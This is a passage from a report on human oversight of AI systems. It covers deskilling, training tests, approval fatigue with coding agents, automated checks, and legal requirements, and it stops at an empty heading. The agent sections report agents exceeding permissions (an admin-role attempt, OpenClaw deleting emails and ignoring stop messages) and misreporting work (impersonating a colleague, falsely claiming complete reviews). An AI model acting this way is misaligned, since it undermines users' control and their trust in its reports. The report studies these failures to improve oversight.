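| *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) | 53 | Over three years, while AI was in use in other rooms | No decline in adenoma detection |

The Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, was prospective and covered 5,013 examinations. Neither change in the table was statistically significant. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one, so the trial is weak evidence against a loss of that size.

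Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the two studies measured doctors at different times. Both studies could be right if doctors become less attentive while they are used to having AI and recover after it is gone. The Polish study's timing is more relevant to oversight, since a loan officer has to catch errors while using the system every day.

The three-year Japanese study measured performance during use and still found no decline. Doctors who already had high detection rates continued to improve without AI. But Pedersen and colleagues warn that people also improve with time, so three years of ordinary practice could hide some loss. The study also wasn't randomised, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

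People who learn the job with AI from the start may be affected differently. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI did better in their later independent work than those who trained without it, but the study included only six doctors.

Loss of skill from using AI is therefore plausible but unproven, at least in colonoscopy. None of these studies tested whether doctors became worse at noticing the AI's own mistakes, which is the skill an overseer needs most. Until someone tests this, deployers can take two fairly easy precautions that van de Sande and colleagues recommend, which are to schedule practice with the AI switched off and to keep separate records of how well people perform with and without it.

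### How to test a training programme

A bank can test whether its own training course works by planting errors in old loan files and having officers review them before and after the course. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that the test has to record needless overrides as well as the errors officers catch. The paper also says that people must be able to tell which decisions are theirs to make, so the bank could include a few files that officers should refer to someone else.

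The test also needs a comparison group, because officers may improve just by taking it twice. Suppose the bank randomly chooses 20 of its 40 officers to take the course in January and puts the rest on a waiting list. In each test, every officer reviews 200 recommendations, 20 of them wrong.

| Share of planted errors caught | Before the course | Just after | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
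| Officers who took the course | 50% | 70% | 61% |
| Officers on the waiting list | 50% | 58% | 57% |

If both groups override about 10% of sound recommendations throughout, the immediate effect of the course is

$$(70 - 50) - (58 - 50) = 12 \text{ percentage points}$$

and not the 20 that the bank would have reported without the waiting list. Three months later, the effect is $(61 - 50) - (57 - 50) = 4$ points, so the benefit seems to have faded and the bank should consider a refresher. Even with 20 officers in each group, though, the margin of error on these effects is about 10 points either way, and wider if some officers improve much more than others. The bank could be fairly confident that the course helped at first, but couldn't distinguish 4 points from no effect. A smaller bank would have to combine results from several courses.

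Each test needs new files of similar difficulty, or officers will remember the answers. Half of the officers can start with one set and half with the other, in case one set is easier. Given what happened in Berlin, the planted errors should include kinds that the course didn't cover. If officers catch more misread overtime but no more of anything else, the course has taught them to spot one fault, which is useful but shouldn't count as a general ability to oversee the system. The bank also has to report how many officers missed the later tests, because those officers may have learned least.

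The bank could compare practice with AI literacy by giving the second group a general AI course of the same length instead of leaving it on a waiting list. This would also help control for the possibility that any training makes people try harder for a while.

Outcomes are harder to test, because wrongful refusals may be rare and the bank may not discover them all. The bank could train branches at different times and compare how many refusals are overturned on appeal in trained and untrained branches during the same months. It would also have to track how many applicants appeal, since a drop in successful appeals could just mean that fewer people are appealing.

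A system update can make good training out of date. Suppose a new version reads overtime correctly but sometimes counts a partner's debts twice. Officers who learned to open the second page of the payslip may keep doing so and never look at the debts. Before the new version goes live, the bank can run it on old files and put the mistakes it makes into a new test. If officers who did well in January now miss most of the errors, they need training on the new version before the bank can count them as a safeguard, even though their certificates are still valid.

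## What changes when the AI system is an agent that works for hours?

When an AI agent works for hours, its user has to oversee a long series of actions rather than judge one output at a time. A loan officer gets a recommendation, decides on it and opens the next file. The manager of the flats might instead ask an agent to find a tenant for an empty flat, and over an afternoon the agent rewrites the listing, answers forty enquiries, books viewings and orders a repair. The manager can approve a plan beforehand, approve or watch the actions as they happen, or review the finished work. A plan is short enough to read, but the agent may not follow it. The actions show what the agent really did, but few people will read them all. By the time the manager reviews the finished work, it may be too late to cancel the repair.

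Long tasks also give small error rates time to add up. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, start from a simple baseline. If a task needs $N$ steps and the agent gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{all steps right}) = p^N$$

With $p = 0.99$, this falls below one half at 69 steps. Real agents can repair some errors, and one error can make the next more likely, so the formula is only a rough guide.

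Many agents used in business don't run for nearly that long. Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed systems and found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, according to Wang and colleagues. The best field data on longer work come from coding agents, which write, run and change software.

### Approving one action at a time

The obvious way to keep control of an agent is to make it ask before it acts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

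A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether people are checking commands, because if one in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99% of them. To test whether people were checking, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the testers saw one permission request for a clearly dangerous command, which did nothing if approved. Anthropic also ran the same commands through *auto mode*, in which an automated check reviews each action and blocks the risky ones. The published figures can be used to calculate how often the testers and auto mode agreed.

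| | Tester rejected the command | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89%. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the check alone. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the likely explanation, but people who click quickly also get through more requests, so the testers who reached 50 may have differed from the others from the start.

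The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to remove most of the requests. More importantly, the announcement gives no false alarm rate for the testers or the check, so readers can't calculate $d'$ for either. At Gusto, a payroll company, only about 10% of sessions included a block, so the check evidently doesn't block nearly everything in practice.

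### Do fewer approvals mean less control?

Many users had stopped approving individual actions before Anthropic changed the default. Anthropic studied this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

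Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In Baum and Laux's terms, the first approach is a gate and the second is a switch.

Giving up permission requests could be a good exchange, because people don't lose much if they reject only 13.6% of dangerous commands. They seem to take decisions about plans more seriously. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan can determine hundreds of later actions, so rejecting one may give a user more control than reading every command. However, Anthropic doesn't report whether the rejected plans were the bad ones, and some users may have changed their minds about what they wanted.

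The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of good supervision than it looks. People who have turned off approvals have no other way to intervene, so they would interrupt more even if they were paying less attention. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, also notes that manual approval was the default, so part of the shift away from it may just be users setting up the product the way they like it.

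Some of those settings look more like a way to avoid interruptions than a plan for supervising the agent. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking for approval. Nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow practically any command. They no longer reviewed commands before they ran, and they could stop the agent only if they were watching.

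Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have started in auto mode, where an automated check replaces the user's manual approval of actions. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions manually again. Anthropic still recommends manual review of high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on.

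Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. According to a model that graded the harm, severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is much weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

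So fewer approvals needn't mean less control, provided that something else catches dangerous actions and the user still makes the decisions that matter. The number of approvals doesn't show whether these conditions hold. The manager using the agent that lets flats could approve every calendar entry but never see the choice of tenant, and would then have very little control. An assessor could list the decisions that reach the manager, then plant a bad one of each kind and check whether the manager rejects it.

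### How developers oversee agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervised coding agents. Most were experienced programmers who used agents every day. They described four kinds of oversight, two of which take place before the agent starts work.

| Kind of oversight | What developers did | What made it difficult |
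|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Wrote standing instructions and listed things the agent must never delete | They knew little about how the agent worked, and several felt they had little control over it |
| Planning together | Drafted a plan with the agent and split the task into small pieces | It was hard to tell how much detail the agent needed |
| Monitoring during the work | Glanced at logs, or didn't look at all | Correcting the agent midway was unreliable |
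| Review afterwards | Read the changes and ran tests | There was a lot of unfamiliar code, and each fix meant reviewing it again |

The third row matters most for an agent that runs for hours. One developer found that giving the agent the right information partway through didn't get it back on track, so the developer had to stop, rewrite the request and start again. A redirect drill would reveal that the developer could stop the agent but not redirect it.

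When developers reviewed the agent's work afterwards, they relied on four rules of thumb. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and they took passing tests as proof that the code was right. They skimmed the agent's output and explanations for signs of trouble. They also trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One developer had recently released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

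Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair for a prototype, where mistakes do little harm. The last shortcut is the most worrying because it removes scrutiny where the developer is least able to notice a mistake.

Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, and they mostly gave agents small tasks. If an agent finishes in a few minutes, it makes sense to wait and check the result. Someone whose agent runs all night might need to watch more, or might watch even less. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that nearly all the oversight evidence it uses predates agents that work for long periods.

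### When the tests pass

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment, examined how well people do when passing tests are misleading. In it, 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was right in two tasks. In two others, it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail. The last two had a silent fault: the checks passed, but the code broke one of the requirements. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

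Participants missed 43 of the 71 silent faults with usable results. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants readily noticed the faults that made the checks fail.

Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents was not detectably related to success. The benefit of programming skill fits the mammogram study, in which experience in the underlying job partly protected people against wrong advice.

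Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Repairing the code must account for part of the difference. But participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing in the successful attempts, probably because they were reading or thinking. Measuring oversight by counting clicks and keystrokes could therefore rank the best reviewers last.

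Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more useful than asking how confident they were. Sixteen participants found one silent fault but missed the other, and they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on a five-point thoroughness scale for the task where they found the fault. The ratings were useful for comparing one person's tasks, but not for comparing different people. A bank or a software company could recheck a piece of work when someone rates their thoroughness lower than usual.

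A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the real decline could be much smaller. If the decline holds up, people supervising an agent that is right most of the time will quickly lose the caution they gained from its last mistake.

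### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that much of the difficulty of supervising agents comes from their design. Users have to do their own work while supervising the agent, which produces material faster than they can read it. Routine approvals encourage quick, automatic judgements, and people find it hard to switch to careful analysis in the middle of a task. Over time, they also lose practice in the work they are supposed to check, which makes them worse at supervising it.

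The paper adds that poor oversight could affect how the agent is trained. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success, but a tired user is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If developers then train the agent on those approvals, it will produce more such summaries, and users will have even less reason to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and don't measure it. The risk is also a reason to be careful about training on users' corrections and ratings, since their quality depends on how alert the user was.

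The remedies fall into six groups. The right-hand column applies each to the agent that lets flats.

| Group | Example from the paper | For the manager of the flats |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Users record their own view before they see the agent's | The manager picks the best applicants before opening the agent's shortlist |
| Decision design | The agent works within set limits and groups related actions for review | The agent books viewings freely but presents all repair orders together |
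| Behavioural monitoring | Planted errors, and records of whether review gets faster while approvals stay constant | A planted double booking shows whether the manager still reads the calendar |
| Training and exercises | Regular practice without AI | The manager answers all the enquiries one day a month |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation and shared shifts | A colleague takes over reviewing during busy weeks |
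| Role design | The overseer doesn't benefit from approving the output | Whoever checks the tenancy earns no commission on it |

Some of the remedies could work against each other. Adding friction to every action would bring back the constant requests that people learned to click through, so friction makes sense only after decision design has reduced the number of requests. The paper acknowledges that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the records to judge staff performance. Research on older kinds of automation supports several of the remedies, but the paper doesn't test the remedies together on people who supervise agents.

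One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent acts. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives some support to both views. People who often used agents were no better at finding silent faults, which suggests that use alone doesn't teach oversight. But after participants saw how their first three solutions had turned out, their success with silent faults rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice with the tasks may explain some of that increase. If seeing the outcomes explains the rest, people can adapt when someone shows them what they missed, which rarely happens in everyday use.

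In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi agree with Anthropic about approval fatigue and also include automated checks among their remedies. Anthropic's change mainly spares users from routine decisions, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi ask developers and employers to use the attention this saves to keep people capable of making the remaining ones.

### Choosing which work to review

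If nobody can review everything an agent does, the agent's confidence can help people decide what to check. Wang and colleagues mention a study by the company Scale AI, *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), in which two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points but needed very different amounts of human review to reach the same reliability.

Sixteen AI systems worked through 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system searched the record, gave a verdict and stated its confidence. The rule was to accept verdicts above a confidence threshold and send the rest to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

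$$R = c\,a + (1 - c)\,h$$

where $c$ is the share of verdicts accepted without review, $a$ is the accuracy of those verdicts, and $h$ is the share of reviewed cases that the clinician gets right.

| | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Share of cases needing review to qualify at 76% | 39.2% | 29.6% |

In a hospital with 1,000 such questions a month, clinicians would have to review 96 more cases with GPT-5.4 than with Sonnet 5, probably because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was better at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Chatrath and colleagues chose thresholds that reached 81% on half of the cases, to leave a margin for error when they tested the rule on the other half. By a rough calculation, clinicians who picked cases at random would have had to review just under half of them to reach that level with either system. Using stated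 confidence to choose the cases reduced that share to 39% for GPT-5.4 and 30% for Sonnet 5.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that this kind of sorting depends on discrimination rather than calibration, so it can work even if the stated percentages are wrong.

However, no clinician reviewed any cases in the READY study. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. With worse reviewers, both systems would need more review and might not reach the target. People missed many silent faults in the coding experiment, so a hospital would need to measure its own reviewers' accuracy, $h$, before relying on these figures.

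The rule also applies only once the agent has finished. That is fine for an audit of old records, but not for work that has effects along the way, such as sending emails. For such work, an evaluator has to run the agent with the interventions in place, because stopping or correcting it changes what happens afterwards.

### How the agent's own behaviour affects control

A user has more control over an agent that asks when instructions are unclear, stays within its limits, stops when told and reports its work accurately. If the agent doesn't do these things, even a careful user may learn about a problem too late.

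According to AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode*, an Anthropic study found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification twice as often as users interrupted it. These questions can give users a say in decisions they didn't expect, but too many would bring back approval fatigue. The figure doesn't show whether Claude Code asked about the right things.

Agents sometimes exceed their limits while pursuing an ordinary goal. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check blocked the attempt. Permissions that enforce limits are more dependable than an agent's tendency to respect them, so an assessor should find out which of the two is in place.

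In one run described by Wang and colleagues, an agent breached its limits and gave misleading reports. The agent, working in a simulated software company, had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some files. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", then sent its question to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply. A user who read only those reports would have blamed a slow colleague, and would have had to check the earlier messages and account changes to find the real problem.

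The record of an agent's run often contains evidence that contradicts an error before the run fails. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems and found such evidence in 68. Agents acted on it in only seven runs. The original error typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through a run. A separate human or automated reviewer who reads the record early could therefore catch errors that the final summary leaves out. A language model classified the failures and no human checked its classifications, so the exact numbers may change.

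Agents also misreport their own checking. In a test that Wang and colleagues cite, coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, or more than half of all runs, they claimed a complete review or didn't disclose that they had skipped files. The manager of the flats could ask the agent for a list of the enquiries it had read and compare it with the inbox. That would be much safer than accepting "all enquiries answered".

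*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests how well AI assistants support users' agency. It uses language models to simulate users' requests and to grade the answers on six behaviours, including asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to the user and avoiding manipulation of the user's values. Support was low to moderate overall and varied considerably between developers. Anthropic's models scored best overall but worst on avoiding value manipulation.

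Models that were more capable or trained to follow instructions didn't consistently give better support, so a deployer can't assume that an upgrade will improve users' control. The benchmark is also of limited use for agents that work for hours, because a good answer to a request doesn't show whether a system will stop halfway through a task.

### A stop command that didn't work

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, lost control of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that was managing an email inbox. The agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Yue had told it to confirm before acting, but on the real inbox it began deleting messages without asking.

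Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Yue posted screenshots of messages ordering the agent to stop, but the messages didn't work. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," Yue wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), and described running to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb". OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an automatically generated incident summary, reports that hundreds of emails were lost.

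The circuit of control failed in its last part, where the user's command has to take effect. Yue could see what the agent was doing, understood that it was wrong and decided to stop it. Lack of expertise was hardly the problem. But until Yue reached the computer, the agent wasn't carrying out instructions, so it was in what TS 8200 calls an out of control state.

An earlier safeguard, the instruction to "confirm before acting," had already failed, and nothing outside the agent seems to have enforced it. Wang and colleagues note that a system can lose a constraint when it condenses the history of a long task, so an instruction that works for ten messages may no longer work after a thousand. A mailbox permission that let the agent read and label messages but not delete them would have prevented deletion even if the agent had lost the instruction.

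The stop command had the same weakness, since it was another message to the agent. A more dependable control would cut off the agent's access to the mailbox directly, from any device. Restarting also needs care, because some agents repeat actions they have already completed, including payments. Weeks of success on a test inbox couldn't have revealed the problem with the stop command unless Yue had also practised using it. For the manager of the flats, a realistic stop drill would begin with the agent halfway through the inbox and the manager out at a viewing with only a phone.

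## What do laws and standards require, and what evidence do they accept?

European law probably wouldn't require the manager of the flats to practise stopping the agent from a phone. The EU's AI Act applies its human oversight rules only to high-risk systems, and its list of high-risk uses doesn't include choosing tenants for private flats. The list does include lending, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the example of credit scoring that denies people a loan. The bank will therefore have to meet rules on its loan officers' powers and training, while the manager only has to take some steps towards AI literacy.

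An assessor is likely to come across six instruments besides the Act, most of them voluntary. ALTAI is a self-assessment list that a group of experts wrote for the European Commission in 2020. ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that McCormack and Bendechache drew on for their training criterion, is also voluntary, though a customer can make certification a condition of a contract. The German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS publishes a catalogue for assessing AI applications. The US standards institute NIST released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, for any organisation that wants to use it.

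The other two bind parts of the US government. The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies in April 2025, replacing a memorandum from the Biden administration. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, applies to the US military.

| Instrument | Control | Feedback | Training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
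| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Overseers can override outputs and stop the system | Overseers can notice anomalies and interpret outputs | Deployers assign people with competence, training and authority | Mostly the provider's documentation and the deployer's records |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Not covered | Not covered | Measures to support AI literacy | Any record of such measures |
| ALTAI | Is there a stop button or a safe way to abort? | Do users understand the system's decisions? | Have overseers had specific training? | The organisation's own answers |
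| ISO/IEC 42001 | Processes for responsible use | Information for users, and a way to report harm | Staff are competent for their work | Documents, which an auditor can check |
| Fraunhofer catalogue | A suitable division of tasks between people and the system | Information for users | Users are equipped for their role | A written argument with supporting documents and tests |
| NIST framework | Ways to override or switch off a system | Channels for users to report problems and appeal | Processes for assessing operators' proficiency | Whatever the organisation documents |
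| M-25-21 | Human oversight and intervention, with a fail-safe where practicable | Feedback from users and the public | Adequate training and assessment | The agency's tests and documents |
| Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 | Human judgment over the use of force | Clear information on system status | Certified training, with periodic review | Training certificates and a demonstration before use |

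Feedback means different things in different rows. In the AI Act and the directive, it is mainly status information. In the NIST framework and M-25-21, it is mainly what users report to the organisation, which may never reach the system. The directive comes closest to requiring that corrections work, because tests must show that the military can reprogram a weapon fast enough to fix unintended behaviour. However, engineers make those corrections, not the operator. A bank could probably satisfy every civilian row with a system on which its loan officers' corrections have no effect.

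### Who has to do what under the AI Act

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, override that output, and stop the system. These requirements cover the whole circuit in the loan example, including the officer's understanding, which the ISO definitions of controllability leave out.

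The article is weaker on automation bias. It requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on the system, and a provider could argue that a line of text on the screen is enough. The physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI course presumably knew that ChatGPT makes mistakes, yet its wrong advice still lowered their scores.

A provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to put in place. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The authority requirement gives an assessor a reason to object if an officer needs a supervisor's signature for every rejection. Neither article limits how many files an officer has to clear in an hour, but an officer who has two minutes per file could reasonably say that the bank hasn't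 provided the necessary support.

Deployers must monitor how a high-risk system works in practice, but a bank meets this duty by following the existing financial rules on internal governance.

The provider of a lending system can certify its own compliance by checking its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, without an outside body. The documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs. The Act also requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics they have set in advance, but it doesn't require the people who will oversee the system to take part. A provider could therefore test the accuracy of its credit scores without testing whether loan officers can spot wrong ones.

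A strict regulator could still demand more, because Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system *effectively*, and a provider that has never watched anyone try to do so has little basis for claiming that they can. Langer, Lazar and Baum's contrast between checklists and empirical tests is partly about how to read Article 14. No court has settled the question because the article doesn't apply yet.

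### What changed in 2026

The rules on high-risk systems were due to apply to lending from August 2026. In June, the European Parliament approved a delay by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The amending law entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postpones Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason given in the recitals is that technical standards were late. Without the delay, companies would have had to comply before anyone had agreed on the details of how to do so.

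The delay will last longer for some systems. If a bank puts a lending system into service in November 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Lawyers will probably argue about whether retraining the model counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. For regulated products, the Commission can also limit specific requirements, including those on human oversight, where other EU law already gives equal protection.

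Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied to all providers and deployers since February 2025. It originally required them to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level" of literacy among their staff. Under the new wording, they must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", considering what staff already know and the people on whom the system will be used, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual.

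The European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals that strict obligations didn't suit every kind of provider and deployer and put an extra burden on smaller companies in particular. The Commission and member states now have to help, for example by offering training and publishing practical examples of how to comply.

The old duty was vague, but it let an inspector argue that a bank's loan officers had insufficient AI literacy if none of them knew that the system could misread a payslip. After the change, the bank could reply that it had sent everyone a video. Article 26 will set a higher standard for these officers, but until December 2027, Article 4 is the only training rule in the Act that applies to them.

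The Commission has never required much proof in its guidance. Its published answers on AI literacy, written for the original wording, state that organisations don't need a certificate and can keep an internal record of training and other measures. Such a record usually shows only who attended. The Commission also collects examples of companies' literacy programmes but warns that copying one doesn't create a presumption of compliance. A bank can therefore comply without buying a course, which wouldn't guarantee compliance anyway.

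The amending law gives one regulator, the Commission's AI Office, stronger powers to gather evidence. The Office supervises certain AI systems built on general-purpose models, mainly where the same company or group developed both the model and the system. Its officials can enter business premises, order a company to give access to a system and explain it, and question staff and record their answers. An official who asked an employee how the system treats overtime pay would learn more than from the training register. But most banks that buy a lending system from another company will remain under national supervision.

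### Questionnaires and audits

ALTAI covers all three criteria in a few questions. It asks whether a person is in the loop, on the loop or in command, whether those people have had specific training in how to exercise oversight, and whether there is a stop button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation. It also asks whether the organisation continuously surveys users on whether they understand the system's decisions. Such surveys at least gather evidence from users, although they would measure how well users think they understand.

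The list works best during design, when its questions will remind a developer who has forgotten the stop button. It is weak evidence for an outsider, because the organisation assesses itself and a "yes" gives little information. Summer Yue could have answered "yes" to the question about aborting OpenClaw until the day her messages failed to stop it.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to work out what competence people need, make sure they have it through education, training or experience, and keep documents as evidence. If the organisation acts to fill a gap, it must also evaluate whether the action worked. An auditor could use this requirement to ask for test results from before and after a course, but the standard doesn't say how to evaluate the action, so another auditor might accept a satisfaction survey.

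Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 also covers the organisation's management system, not any particular AI system. A bank could hold a valid certificate because it has a good process for identifying what training its staff need, even if it hasn't finished applying that process to a new lending system.

The Fraunhofer catalogue starts from a specific application. Assessors first judge how much harm could result if the application fell short in each of six areas, one of which is autonomy and control. Where the possible harm is more than low, they set criteria, describe the measures in place, and argue whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They can use test results in this argument, which could include results from a seeded-error test or a stop drill. The quality of the assessment depends heavily on the assessor, because one who doesn't know about such tests could still write a coherent argument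 from the design documents alone.

### The American civilian documents

Several items in the NIST framework relate to the three criteria. They call for organisations to define, assess and document processes for operator proficiency and human oversight, and to assign responsibility for overriding or deactivating a system that isn't performing as intended. Organisations should also give users and affected people ways to report problems and appeal outcomes, and include this feedback when they evaluate the system.

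The framework has organisations assess their processes for operator proficiency rather than the proficiency itself, which they could test. The bank could review its training process every year and record that the process is in place, without ever giving an officer a file with a planted error to see whether the officer catches it. NIST intended the framework to suit organisations of any size in any sector, and set no pass mark.

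M-25-21 has more force because federal agencies must follow it. It sets minimum practices for *high-impact* AI, which broadly means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. They include testing before deployment, adequate training and assessment for the people who operate the system, suitable human oversight, and a way for affected people to appeal. Agencies had a year to put the practices in place, and must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply unless a senior official grants a waiver.

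The memorandum's requirement for testing before deployment could produce good evidence about control if agencies test the system and its operators together. For example, a benefits agency could run old claims through its system and have caseworkers review the results. If it instead tested the software and trained the caseworkers separately, it could still report both practices as complete. It would then know how often the system was wrong and how many caseworkers attended the training, but not how many errors they would miss.

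### Demonstrating control before a weapon enters use

Directive 3000.09 comes closest to requiring proof that operators can do their job. It applies to weapons that can select and engage targets with varying amounts of human involvement. Its central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Its design requirements cover all three criteria. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, for instance by showing which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. It must also "provide transparent feedback on system status" and give clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator.

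The military services must certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities. They must also review the training periodically, so that operators understand the limits of the system's autonomy in realistic conditions, including enemy action against it. A certificate alone would be the same kind of evidence as the bank's training register. But for weapons that need senior approval, three senior officials must also verify before fielding that the interfaces, training and system capabilities "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgment.

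This treats the operator and the machine as parts of one system, and anyone reviewing a demonstration could see whether operators had enough training to use the interface. Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS did not include a demonstration of pilots facing a realistic sensor fault. The Department of Defense directive defines system failure to include human error and faulty interaction between people and machines. Under that definition, a confusing display that leads an operator to attack the wrong target is a system failure whose risk should be reduced in advance, however much the operator is to blame.

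The directive also requires suitable testing of any change made to the system after the first operational tests, to confirm that critical safety features still work. A substantially different version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review. The civilian instruments are much less specific about when a new version invalidates the old evidence.

There are large exceptions, however. Several kinds of weapon don't need senior review, including those that engage only targets an operator has selected and some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The directive doesn't define an "appropriate" level of judgment, so officials decide what the demonstration has to show.

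Labels matter because a weapon's category determines which review it gets. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". Outsiders also have little chance to judge the demonstrations. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has reviewed. The written requirement is the strongest in the table, but there is hardly any public evidence of how strictly officials enforce it.

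The directive may also change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. The 2023 version was still the core policy that month, according to DefenseScoop, and the update was still pending in late July. A newer version could drop the requirement for a demonstration, so anyone who relies on it should check the current text.

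### Complying on paper

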